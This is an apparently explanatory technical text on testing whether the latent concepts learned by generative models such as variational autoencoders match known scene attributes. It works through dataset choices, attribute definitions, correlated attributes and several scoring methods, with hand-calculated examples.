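# Checking Learned Latent Concepts Against True Attributes in Generative Models

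## Latent concepts, attributes and what a match between them claims

A generative model is a program that learns from example images how to produce new ones. Many such models use a short list of internal numbers, and researchers often describe each number as holding a familiar attribute, such as an object's colour, size or position. RAISE, a model that fills in missing panels of visual puzzles, is described this way. Researchers usually don't write these meanings into the model by hand. The numbers come from training, so someone has to check afterwards whether the one labelled "size" really follows size. This check is feasible with computer-drawn test images because the drawing program records the true size, colour and position of everything in the picture.

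People check learned concepts against true attributes because they use a model's named concepts to infer the reasons for its answers. Explanations of image classifiers commonly highlight the pixels that most influenced the answer. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car, where the highlighted pixels don't show whether the answer depended on the car, its redness or its sportiness. An explanation in terms of concepts would show which, provided the concepts mean what their names suggest.

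A learned concept sometimes doesn't match its name. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that predicts concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope) from a local biopsy and uses them to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers, so during training the number named "tumour grade" can come to carry information about spread as well. A doctor who then corrects the grade unknowingly changes that information too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, find that models can reach high accuracy with low-quality concepts, even when the researcher fixes the step from concepts to answer in advance.

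### Encoder, decoder and the code between them

A model's encoder turns an image into a few numbers, called a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels is 4,096 numbers, while its code might have ten. Each of the ten is a latent concept, "latent" because its value isn't in the image file and the encoder has to infer it. A latent concept can also be a small block of numbers that belong together. An encoder and a decoder that learn jointly to reproduce their input form an autoencoder. Plain autoencoders reproduce images well but are poor at generating new ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that codes picked at random usually decode into meaningless pictures.

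The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, gets around this with noise. For each latent number the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The model then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the decoder has to rebuild the image from this noisy z. Training maximises

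E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expression on the left is high when the decoder, given the noisy code z, assigns a high probability to the original image x. The expression on the right is a penalty that measures how far the encoder's output distribution q(z | x) lies from a fixed reference p(z), here the standard normal. For a single latent number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the code is noise unrelated to the image. An output of μ = 1.5 with σ = 0.2 has a penalty of about 2.25, so keeping such a precise value is worthwhile only if it raises the left expression by more than that.

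This objective has no term for size or colour. However, the latent numbers are independent of one another under the reference distribution, and Kim and Mnih (2018) argue in *Disentangling by Factorising* that pushing the codes towards independence makes the model more likely to give each property its own number. Researchers have to test whether this has happened in a particular model. To do so, they generally drop the noise and take the mean μ as the value of the latent concept, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

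### Attributes, and two ways to encode them

An attribute is a property of the depicted scene whose true value the tester knows for each test image. Many papers call it a "ground-truth factor" or "generating factor". The list of attributes for real photographs has no obvious end. In *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*, Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) name tumour texture, tumour location, brain shape, scanning protocol and image contrast as factors in a brain scan, and think it unrealistic to identify every factor.

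A representation is disentangled when each latent concept carries exactly one attribute, and mixed, or entangled, when a latent concept carries several. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Measuring Disentanglement* that no definition is unanimously accepted, and the common versions differ in whether they start from the latent concept or the attribute. Kim and Mnih ask that a change in one latent number correspond to a change in one attribute. Locatello and colleagues describe the intuition that a change in one attribute should change one part of the code.

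A single number for an angle jumps from 2π back to 0 when the object completes a turn, so a model may do better with two numbers, the sine and the cosine. Each depends only on the angle, but both change when the object rotates. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore distinguish modularity (each latent number depends on only one attribute) from compactness (each attribute is encoded in as few latent numbers as possible). They add explicitness, meaning that the attribute's value can be recovered from the code. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) argues for leaving compactness out of the definition of disentanglement, and the sine and cosine example seems to support this.

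In a small example, each picture shows one grey square on a black background. The squares differ in two attributes, size s and brightness b, which vary independently. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so s = 1 means one standard deviation larger than average and b = −1 means one standard deviation darker than average. Two encoders take these pictures as input.

- Clean encoder: z1 = s, z2 = b
- Mixed encoder: z1 = (2s + b)/√5, z2 = (s + 2b)/√5

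Dividing by √5 keeps the variance of each mixed number at 1, since (4 + 1)/5 = 1. For three particular squares the values are:

| Square | Size s (clean z1) | Brightness b (clean z2) | Mixed z1 | Mixed z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.57 |

The mixed encoder has lost nothing. Doubling its z1 and subtracting its z2 cancels the brightness and leaves 3s/√5, and the same move with the roles swapped leaves 3b/√5. So

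s = √5(2z1 − z2)/3 and b = √5(2z2 − z1)/3.

For square A this gives √5(2 × 1.118 − 0.894)/3 = 1, which is the correct value. The clean encoder requires no solving, because its code is already s and b. A good enough decoder could redraw every square perfectly from either encoder's code, so the quality of the rebuilt images is no evidence about which encoder a model has.

### Why order, scale and sign do not matter

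Suppose a third encoder outputs z1 = −3b and z2 = s/2. It swaps the two concepts, rescales both and flips the sign of one. Researchers count it as just as good as the clean encoder, partly because no data could rule it out. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument for the simplest case, where the observations are a weighted sum of independent hidden sources plus an offset. Multiplying a source by three and dividing its weights by three leaves every observation the same. So does reordering the sources along with their weights, or shifting a source and adjusting the offset to compensate.

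That cannot be the whole reason, because a decoder can also undo mixing, using only the two formulas for s and b above. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone cannot rule out mixing without assumptions about the model and the data. The case against mixing has to rest on what a person can do with one latent concept by itself.

Marconato and colleagues describe this as a game of transferring names. A person has a knob for each attribute and a display of the latent concepts, turns one knob at a time, and tries to work out which name belongs to which concept. With the clean encoder, the size knob moves only z1, so z1 gets the name "size". If the concepts are reordered, the name goes to a different slot. Rescaling changes the units, as from inches to centimetres. After a sign flip, high values mean small squares, which the person can discover by turning the knob once or twice. With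 the mixed encoder, the size and brightness knobs each move both concepts. Squares A and C differ in both size and brightness but share a z1 of 1.12, so no name a person would use fits z1.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with an electrical circuit whose true quantities are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A code of (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) counts as full recovery, the strongest kind that a theorem can guarantee. If every number in the code is instead a weighted sum of all four quantities, and the sums can be inverted, the code preserves all the information but does not isolate any of the quantities.

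Marconato and colleagues also require a latent concept to rise steadily, or fall steadily, as the attribute increases. Without this requirement, a concept could depend on size alone, and so be disentangled by the definition above, but still scramble the order of sizes by giving small, large and medium squares the values 1, 2 and 3. Hardly anyone could interpret such a concept.

### Four claims behind one word

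When a researcher reports that a latent concept matches size, the word "matches" can stand for at least four claims:

- the concept predicts size;
- it carries nothing besides size;
- changing it changes only the size of the object in the decoded image;
- the model uses it this way on new images.

A model can satisfy some of these and fail others, and the evidence differs from one to the next.

Prediction is the easiest to establish. The tester records the concept's value on many images of known size, fits a rule that predicts size from that value, and scores the rule on images not used in the fitting. The clean z1 predicts size perfectly. The mixed z1 has a correlation with size of 2/√5, about 0.89, so the best linear prediction accounts for 80% of the variance in size. A researcher who looked only at this number could easily call the mixed z1 the size concept.

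To find out whether a concept encodes anything besides its attribute, the tester must hold that attribute fixed and vary the others. Squares A and B have the same size but differ in brightness. Going from A to B leaves the clean z1 at 1 but lowers the mixed z1 from 1.12 to 0.45. Marconato and colleagues base their formal definition on this comparison, using the largest shift in the concept's value that any change in the other attributes can cause.

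Such extra information, called leakage, can survive even when training includes the correct values of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns shape and size from fully labelled pictures of white shapes on black. The tester then tries to predict from those two concepts alone whether a shape lies nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so success above chance means that the learned concepts also contain information about position. Parisini and colleagues trained models to compute "concept 1 or concept 2" from two yes-or-no concepts. When the training objective gave little weight to getting the concepts right, the learned values for concept 1 resembled the final answer more than they resembled the true values of concept 1.

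Both of these tests apply to the encoder. The claim about changing a concept concerns the decoder, and testing it requires an intervention in which we set the latent concept to a new value, decode, and measure the attributes of the resulting image. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split this claim into two properties. A concept is consistent with size if the size of the drawn object never changes while the concept stays fixed, however the rest of the code changes. It is restricted to size if changing the concept alone alters nothing besides size. Neither property implies the other. For example, a concept that alters only size is restricted to size, but it is not consistent with size if another concept also alters size. In the mixed code, z1 is neither restricted to size nor consistent with it. By the formulas for s and b, raising z1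 with z2 fixed makes the square both larger and darker, and changing z2 also changes the size.

Decoded images are hard to measure because they come with no record of their true values. Shu and colleagues assume a perfect measuring device in their theory, but in their experiments they test the learned encoder instead, since the program that draws the synthetic images can produce any picture the test needs. That is reasonable, but evidence about the encoder applies to the decoder only to the extent that each undoes the other. Sometimes no encoder can undo the decoder. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025), which defines disentanglement through the decoder, gives the example of pictures of several objects in no particular order. Swapping the objects in the description leaves the picture unchanged, so it is impossible to determine from the picture which description produced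 it.

To learn how a model handles new images, researchers have to test it on images that differ from the training set in some relevant way, for instance by combining attribute values that never occurred together in training. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, built the code themselves, so they knew its attributes were separated. A decoder received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y of a blurred spot through separate inputs and was trained to draw the spot. The training set included every value of x and every value of y, but no spot in the central region of the picture. When given positions in that region, the networks largely failed, and typically drew several spots instead of one. The networks had memorised training pictures with a similar x or a similar y and laid them on top of each other.

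## Choosing the attributes and the test images

To claim that a concept carries only size, a tester must choose which other attributes to check and which images the claim covers. Michlo, Klein and James note in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023) that a researcher may describe colour by its red, green and blue levels, by hue, saturation and value, or by category, and may split one attribute into several or merge several into one. Papers seldom discuss this choice, yet it can determine whether the same representation counts as disentangled or mixed.

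### Three sets of computer-drawn pictures

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains images of a single white shape on a black background. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains images of a coloured object on a coloured floor in front of a coloured wall. *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) contains 70,000 generated puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which a person picks the picture that completes a three-by-three grid.

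| Dataset | Attributes (number of values) | Pictures | Every combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32), colour (1) | 737,280 | Yes, once each |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 | Yes, once each |
| RAVEN | number, position, type, size, colour; also uniformity and orientation (a finite set of values each) | 1,120,000 | No, the program samples them |

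The totals for dSprites and 3D Shapes are the products of the numbers in brackets. Since every combination occurs once, the attributes are independent across the full set and nearly independent in a large random sample. A sample taken in file order can be unbalanced, because Matthey and colleagues stored the dSprites pictures with vertical position changing fastest and horizontal position next. The first 10,000 pictures therefore all show the same shape at the same scale, in only ten of the 40 orientations. Colour in dSprites is always white, so no test on these pictures can show whether a model encodes colour.

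Each RAVEN puzzle has 16 pictures, eight in the grid and eight candidate answers. The program that generates the puzzles picks a layout, a set of rules and the attribute values. The rules relate the pictures in each row, for instance by keeping size constant. The program makes wrong answers by changing an attribute of the correct one. Pictures from one puzzle therefore resemble each other, so a tester should put them all in either the fitting set or the scoring set.

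The size of the steps between an attribute's values also matters. Michlo and colleagues argue that a variational autoencoder places two pictures close together in the code when they differ in few pixels, and that in the common datasets pixel differences happen to grow with differences in the attributes. To test this they built XYSquares, in which three squares (red, green and blue), each 8 pixels wide, move over a 64-pixel canvas in steps of 8 pixels. A square never overlaps its previous position, so a move of one step changes as many pixels as a move of seven. The β-VAE (a variational autoencoder that multiplies the penalty by a constant β) and Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of pictures that share some attributes, both separated the squares' six coordinates very badly. Scores rose as Michlo and colleagues shortened the steps towards one pixel while keeping the same attributes and number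 of values. A good result for position on dSprites, where the steps are deliberately small, may not carry over to pictures with larger steps.

### Position and colour in different coordinates

Suppose a code has one concept for a ball's horizontal position x and another for its vertical position y, but the tester lists the ball's distance from the centre and its angle as the attributes. Moving the ball straight outwards from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.66, 0.88) changes only one attribute, the distance, which goes from 1 to 1.1, but it changes both concepts. The code is therefore mixed relative to these attributes, though each concept would match a single attribute if the tester had listed x and y instead.

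*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) uses a ball on a field to argue that neither x and y nor distance and angle are the true description of a position unless we assume something more. We could assume that the attributes are independent. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, this assumption favours x and y on a rectangular field, but distance and angle on a round one. On a round field of radius 1, a ball at x = 0.8 can only have y between −0.6 and 0.6, while every distance occurs at every angle. Simon and colleagues prefer coordinates in which all combinations of values can occur, and that rule also gives different answers for the two fields. So the tester partly chooses the coordinates by choosing the region from which to draw positions.

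Models don't necessarily follow either system. Wu and Wang (2020), in *Disentangling Action Sequences*, trained a β-VAE on pictures of a small rectangle in different places. When they set the positions by distance and angle instead of x and y, the model learned the same concepts as before. When they tilted the rectangle by 45 degrees, the concepts tilted with it, following its long side and the direction across it. In terms of x and y, those concepts are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If x and y are independent with equal variance, each concept has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with both, so a tester who listed x and y as the attributes would call the code mixed. A tester who listed "along the rectangle" and "across the rectangle" would call the same code clean. Wu and Wang used one simple shape and one kind of model, and judged the result from plots, but their experiment shows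 how a low score can come from the list of attributes.

In red-green-blue levels, bright red, yellow and green are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Going from red to yellow raises only the green level, and going from yellow to green lowers only the red. A concept that carries hue is therefore mixed if the attributes are the red, green and blue levels. These attributes would also suit 3D Shapes poorly, since the program varies only the hue and most combinations of the three levels never occur. Using hue as the attribute is difficult too because hue runs in a circle, so a single number for it has a jump, as an angle does between 360 and 0 degrees.

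*WeLa-VAE* (2020) uses weak labels to steer a model towards either x and y or distance and angle. It treats the usual disentanglement scores as unsuitable when the model learns distance and angle but the recorded attributes are still x and y. Instead, it converts the learned distance and angle back into x and y and measures the error. If x and y are recorded for every image, a simpler option is to convert these true values into distance and angle and report the scores for both pairs of attributes.

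### Attributes that vary without being on the list

The program that generates RAVEN's puzzles can rotate objects, but no puzzle rule applies to rotation. A tester who copies only the five attributes that the rules govern will leave rotation out. Carbonneau and colleagues expect most real applications to have several such unmeasured attributes and treat them as a source of noise in the scores.

Leaving an attribute off the list can make a mixed concept look merely noisy. Suppose the squares in the two-attribute example also turn by a small, independent amount t, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder has z1 = (2s + t)/√5 and z2 = b. If the list contains only size and brightness, z1 looks like a slightly noisy size concept, with size accounting for 80% of its variance and brightness for none. Adding rotation to the list shows that z1 mixes size and rotation. But if every test picture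 has the same rotation, size accounts for all of the variance in z1, and z1 looks like a perfect size concept. A concept that carried only rotation would look redundant under the short list, because it would be unrelated to both size and brightness.

An easy check is to draw many pictures with identical values for every listed attribute and see whether the concepts still vary. If they do, either the encoder is noisy or something not on the list is affecting them. The tester can tell which by encoding the same picture twice.

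### Attributes that overlap

Number and position in RAVEN both describe the layout. Position is which cells are filled, so it determines the number of objects. A two-by-two grid has 15 arrangements with at least one filled cell: four with one object, six with two, four with three and one with four. If all 15 were equally likely, specifying one would take log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, about 1.8 of which would specify the number. A concept that carries position perfectly therefore also predicts number perfectly, and the tester would be wrong to call it mixed for that reason.

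The tester can treat the layout as one attribute with 15 values, or use a yes-or-no attribute for each cell and drop number, which is only their sum. The attributes in the second list are closer to independent, because the empty grid is the only missing combination. In the layout with a single centred object, number and position never change, so neither belongs on the list.

A picture with several objects may also have no single size to compare with a concept. When RAVEN's uniformity attribute is off, for example, the objects in a grid may differ in size, type and colour. The tester then needs one size per cell, or some other rule for telling the objects apart. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022) overlays three dSprites shapes in different colours, and the colours give the shapes a fixed order.

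### Attributes without an order, and shapes that repeat

The 3D Shapes data file numbers its four shapes (cube, cylinder, sphere and pill) from 0 to 3. The order is arbitrary, but a correlation computed from these numbers depends on it. With the three dSprites shapes, suppose a concept takes the value 1.0 for squares, 3.0 for ellipses and 1.2 for hearts, and the shapes occur equally often. If the file numbers them square 1, ellipse 2, heart 3, the correlation between concept and shape is 0.09. If it numbers them square 1, heart 2, ellipse 3, the correlation is 0.91, although the concept identifies the shape equally well in both cases. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend that scores for categories assume nothing about the form of the relation, since a model can only assign each category its own region of the latent code. The earlier requirement that a concept rise or fall steadily with its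 attribute also makes no sense for categories.

Rotation values have an order, but a change in rotation may not be visible in the image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) plots the rotations its model inferred on dSprites against the true ones, and each shape's symmetry is clearly visible.

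Matthey and colleagues write that they chose the attribute values so that all pictures would differ, and nearly all do. The 40 orientations run from 0 to 2π, so the first and last are the same. Each step is 360/39 ≈ 9.2 degrees, so ten steps turn a square by 92.3 degrees, which looks like a turn of 2.3 degrees. The pictures before and after those ten steps may differ in a few pixels, but their recorded orientations are about a quarter of a circle apart. If we treat such near-repeats as exact, an ideal encoder has four candidate angles for a square, two for an ellipse and one for a heart. If it chose among them at random, it would be right for (1/4 + 1/2 + 1)/3 ≈ 58% of the pictures.

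A low score for orientation on dSprites is therefore weak evidence against a model. The tester can score hearts alone, restrict all shapes to a quarter turn, or count two angles as equal when they give the same picture.

### Attributes that go together

People with long feet tend to be tall, and a model trained on pictures of people might store foot length and height together as one number for overall size. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a problem that does not show up in the grid-like datasets.

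Correlation in the training images affects what the model learns. Let size and brightness in the two-attribute example be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The clean code (s, b) then has correlated numbers, whereas the reference distribution of a variational autoencoder treats its latent numbers as independent. Now consider

u = (s + b)/√3.6 and v = (s − b)/√0.4.

These two variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so they fit the reference distribution exactly, but each one mixes the attributes. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that when the attributes are correlated and the reference distribution is independent, a model can match the distribution of the training images perfectly only with a mixed code. A model with a clean code would generate combinations of attributes that the training images lack, which would lower the likelihood it assigns to those images.

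To see whether real models behave this way, they drew training images from

p(c1, c2) ∝ exp(−(c1 − αc2)²/2σ²),

where c1 and c2 are the two correlated attributes, α puts them on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All other attributes varied freely. They made five such datasets from 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm. Six kinds of variational autoencoder, with six settings and five random starts each, gave 180 models for every dataset and strength, or 2,880 in all. Another 1,380 models trained with weak supervision bring the total to 4,260.

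The scores reported for three of the datasets measure how hard it is to separate a pair of attributes in the code, and higher scores mean more mixing. Each cell below gives the score for the correlated pair, followed by the median score for the other pairs.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
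| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: first and second joint | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

Mixing increases with correlation in all three, but the effect is large only for 3D Shapes. There the models typically learned one concept along the main line of the correlation and another at right angles to it, much like u and v. The information was still present, since one such model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training. A linear correction fitted on 100 labelled images lowered the 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one attribute often gave perfectly disentangled codes.

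Träuble and colleagues also found that the standard scores, averaged over all attributes, did not reveal the mixed pair. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that its method's score on one standard measure (DCI) fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of attributes in 3D Shapes were correlated. The method may well be more robust to correlation, but this average could also hide a badly mixed pair.

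Correlated attributes in the test images are a separate problem, even for a model trained on independent attributes. If size s and brightness b have a correlation of 0.8 in the test set, the clean latent z1 = s predicts 64% of the variance in brightness, so it appears mixed. The mixed latent z1 = (2s + b)/√5 appears cleaner than it would with independent test attributes, because its correlation with size rises from 0.89 to 0.98.

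Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, respond by changing the goal. Their example is fruit: a concept that carries only the shape of a banana still tells us that the fruit is probably yellow. Asking that the concept contain no information about colour is asking too much. They ask instead that it contain no further information about colour once we know the shape. Write X for the image, Y for an attribute, Z for a latent concept, and I(Z; Y) for their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Then

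- Z is minimal for Y if I(Z; X | Y) = 0, so that once Y is known, the image tells us nothing more about Z;
- Z is sufficient for Y if I(Y; X | Z) = 0, so that once Z is known, the image tells us nothing more about Y.

They prove that a minimal concept is unaffected, at a given value of Y, by the other attributes and by anything in the image that is off the list. A concept is sufficient exactly when the code as a whole determines everything the image reveals about Y and the other concepts add nothing to this one. Two ratios measure how close a concept comes:

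minimality = I(Z; Y)/I(Z; X) and sufficiency = I(Z; Y)/I(Y; X).

The concept that carries the exact arrangement of objects in a two-by-two grid has a sufficiency of 1 for both number and position. Its minimality is 1 for position but only 1.8/3.9 ≈ 0.46 for number, so the two ratios together identify position as its attribute. In the correlated two-attribute example, the clean z1 is minimal for size because it doesn't vary with brightness when size is fixed, whereas the mixed z1 does.

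Almudévar and Ortega first tried their measures on artificial codes with four attributes, where they could set the amount of mixing and the dependence between attributes separately. Only minimality and sufficiency gave a clean code the top score at every level of dependence. When they added noise unrelated to any attribute, only minimality fell. They then trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and 3D Shapes and evaluated them with correlated attributes. Sufficiency remained strongly related to how accurately a classifier could predict an attribute from a single concept, while the relation weakened sharply for the other measures. This is only modest support for sufficiency, because it measures almost the same thing as that accuracy. The result for minimality is more informative. Minimality consistently tracked a separate score for whether a concept stays the same when other attributes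 change, while most other measures tracked that score weakly or not at all.

Almudévar and Ortega want the same mixed concept to score higher as the attributes become more dependent, because its own attribute can then account for most of the information it carries. A mixed concept can therefore score well on test images with strongly correlated attributes, even if changing it to alter size also alters brightness. If a program can draw images with independent attributes, the model should be tested on those, even if it was trained on correlated images. Almudévar and Ortega's measures are most useful when this isn't possible. The measures also require sorting values into bins, which becomes impractical when a concept is a large block of numbers.

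### What to record before computing a score

Two coordinate systems for position and three for colour already allow six lists of attributes. A tester who tries all six and reports the best result will overstate the match, even with every score computed correctly. The remedy is to write the choices down first:

- for each attribute, its coordinates, range and number of values, whether the values have an order or run in a circle, and which shapes look the same at different rotations;
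- every attribute that varies in the pictures but is off the list, and every attribute that stays constant, with its value;
- which attributes determine others, and which combinations are impossible;
- for pictures with several objects, the rule that decides which object's size or colour counts;
- how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated in the training images and, separately, in the test images;
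- how the tester drew the sample and divided it, including whether pictures from the same puzzle ended up in both parts.

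## Measuring how each latent concept depends on each attribute

Once the attributes and test images are chosen, a tester can encode every image and compare the codes with the recorded attribute values. Testers usually organise this comparison in an association matrix, a table with a row for each latent concept and a column for each attribute. Each cell contains a number for how strongly that concept depends on that attribute.

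Researchers use four main methods to fill the cells, and the same code can look much cleaner with one method than with another. The mixed encoder, with z1 = (2s + b)/√5 and z2 = (s + 2b)/√5, is simple enough that all four results can be calculated by hand. The calculations below assume size s and brightness b are normally distributed, and they ignore sampling error unless a number of images is given.

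### Correlation

The Pearson correlation between a concept z and an attribute a is

r = E[(z − z̄)(a − ā)] / (SD(z) · SD(a)),

where z̄ and ā are the means and SD is the standard deviation. Since a flipped sign is harmless, testers use the absolute value. For the mixed z1, the correlation is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 with size and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with brightness. For z2 the two values swap.

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. A concept equal to s³ has a correlation of only 0.77 with size, although each determines the other exactly. Rank correlation avoids this by replacing every value with its position in sorted order before computing r, which gives s³ a correlation of 1. For the mixed z1, the rank correlations (0.89 and 0.43) are close to the Pearson values because the relation was already straight. Rank correlation is a natural choice if we want a concept to move in only one direction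 as its attribute increases.

Both versions miss a concept equal to s². Its covariance with size is E[s³], which is zero because the contributions from large and small squares cancel, and its rank correlation with size is zero for the same reason. The concept therefore looks redundant in the table, even though it shows exactly how far a square's size is from average. A scatter plot of each concept against each attribute would reveal the dependence.

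Some testers use r² instead, which is the share of variance that a straight line explains. For the mixed z1, the values are 0.8 and 0.2. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a score called SAP, which uses r² for continuous attributes and the accuracy of a small decision tree for categories, so the two kinds of column have different scales. With four equally common shapes, a useless concept gets an accuracy of 0.25 for shape, while its r² with size is 0.

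### Mutual information

To estimate mutual information, the tester usually sorts the values of the concept and the attribute into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs together. If P(i, j) is the share of images with the concept in bin i and the attribute in bin j, then

I(z; a) = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

This is zero when the two are independent. It requires no assumption about the shape of the relation, and it works for categories. When z and a are jointly normal, a formula replaces the counting:

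I(z; a) = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

The mixed z1 therefore has −½ log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.16 bits of information about size and −½ log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.16 bits about brightness. For the clean encoder, the formula gives infinity because an exact real number contains unlimited information. With bins, the mutual information is at most the entropy of the binned attribute, which is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for ten equally full bins.

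Mutual information does detect s². If the ten size bins are symmetric around the average, s² narrows the size down to two bins, which gives 2.32 of the 3.32 bits. The missing bit is whether the square is larger or smaller than average. However, mutual information doesn't depend on order, so a concept that scrambles the order of sizes still gets the maximum score.

The bins can distort the result. Carbonneau and colleagues tested versions of a code in which each concept always rises with one attribute, but along an increasingly bent curve. In the most bent version, their formula puts about 97% of the images into the middle two of ten equally wide bins. The measured information then can't exceed about 1.2 bits, although the concept still determines the attribute exactly. Using bins that each contain the same number of images solves this.

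When there are too few images per cell, the counting formula above usually overestimates the information, because chance clusters in sparsely filled cells look like a relation. Carbonneau and colleagues expect the opposite error, in which narrow bins make a strong relation look weak when images are scarce. For two unrelated variables, the expected overestimate is roughly (B₁ − 1)(B₂ − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of bins and N is the number of images. With 20 bins each and 1,000 images, this is 0.26 bits, more than the mixed z1 actually carries about brightness. With 100,000 images, it is 0.003 bits. Randomly shuffling the attribute values and recomputing the table shows how large the overestimate is in practice.

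### The weights of a trained predictor

Correlation and mutual information measure how an attribute relates to one concept at a time. A tester can instead train a predictor that uses the whole code to predict an attribute, and enter each concept's weight in the table. The DCI scores are computed from such a table.

The best linear rule for size from the mixed code is exact: s = √5(2z1 − z2)/3, or about 1.49z1 − 0.75z2. Taking the absolute values of the coefficients and dividing by their sum gives weights of 2/3 for z1 and 1/3 for z2. For brightness the weights swap, so the row for z1 has 2/3 for size and 1/3 for brightness. Comparing the weights is fair only if all concepts have the same variance, as they do here. Otherwise the tester must rescale the concepts first.

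A concept can get a large weight without carrying the attribute. Suppose we keep the mixed z1 but replace z2 with pure brightness. The rule for size becomes s = (√5z1 − b)/2, and z2 gets 31% of the weight although it contains no information about size. The predictor uses z2 to subtract the brightness from z1.

Carbonneau and colleagues describe two common predictors. One is lasso regression, a linear rule with a penalty on large weights. It chooses w1 and w2 to minimise

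½E[(s − w1z1 − w2z2)²] + λ(|w1| + |w2|),

where the tester sets λ. On the mixed code, λ = 0.1 changes the normalised weights from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.80 and 0.20. At λ = 0.15 the weight on z2 is zero, and by symmetry the rule for brightness uses only z2. The table is now identical to the clean encoder's, yet the rule still explains 78% of the variance in size, so nothing looks wrong. The penalty causes a similar error with duplicates. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each attribute in two identical latent numbers, lasso used one copy and ignored the other, which therefore looked redundant.

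The other common predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A concept's weight is the total improvement in prediction from the splits that use it. A forest can fit curved relations, and it handled the duplicates better. Carbonneau and colleagues consider it the best general choice, but it was by far the slowest method they tried. A badly tuned forest also overfits and makes a clean code look mixed.

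Even a forest can miss the link between s² and size if it predicts size as a number. Large and small squares are equally likely at any given value of s², so the best prediction is always the average size, and splitting on s² doesn't improve it. A forest that sorts squares into size categories can use s², because each value of s² rules out most categories.

Considering all concepts together can reveal dependence that considering each one separately misses. Suppose one concept is +1 when size and brightness are both above average or both below it, and −1 otherwise, while a second concept is brightness. On its own, the first concept has zero correlation and zero mutual information with size. Together, the two concepts determine whether the square is larger than average, and a flexible enough predictor can learn this relationship. Whatever the predictor, its accuracy should be reported next to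 the table, because a predictor has weights even when it has learned nothing.

### The fall in variance when one attribute is fixed

The fourth method requires control over the images' attributes. The tester draws a batch of images in which one attribute is fixed and everything else varies, then compares each concept's variance in this batch with its variance over all images. Kim and Mnih use this comparison in their FactorVAE score, after dividing each latent number by its standard deviation over the full data.

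Fixing size makes the 2s/√5 term in the mixed z1 constant and leaves only b/√5 to vary, so the variance of z1 falls by 80%, from 1 to 0.2. In z2, 2b/√5 still varies, so the variance falls by only 20%, to 0.8. These falls equal the squared correlations between size and each concept because the relationships are linear. In general, the average fall is the share of a concept's variance that the attribute accounts for through any relationship, linear or not. For example, a concept equal to s² loses all its variance when size is fixed, so this method easily detects its dependence on size.

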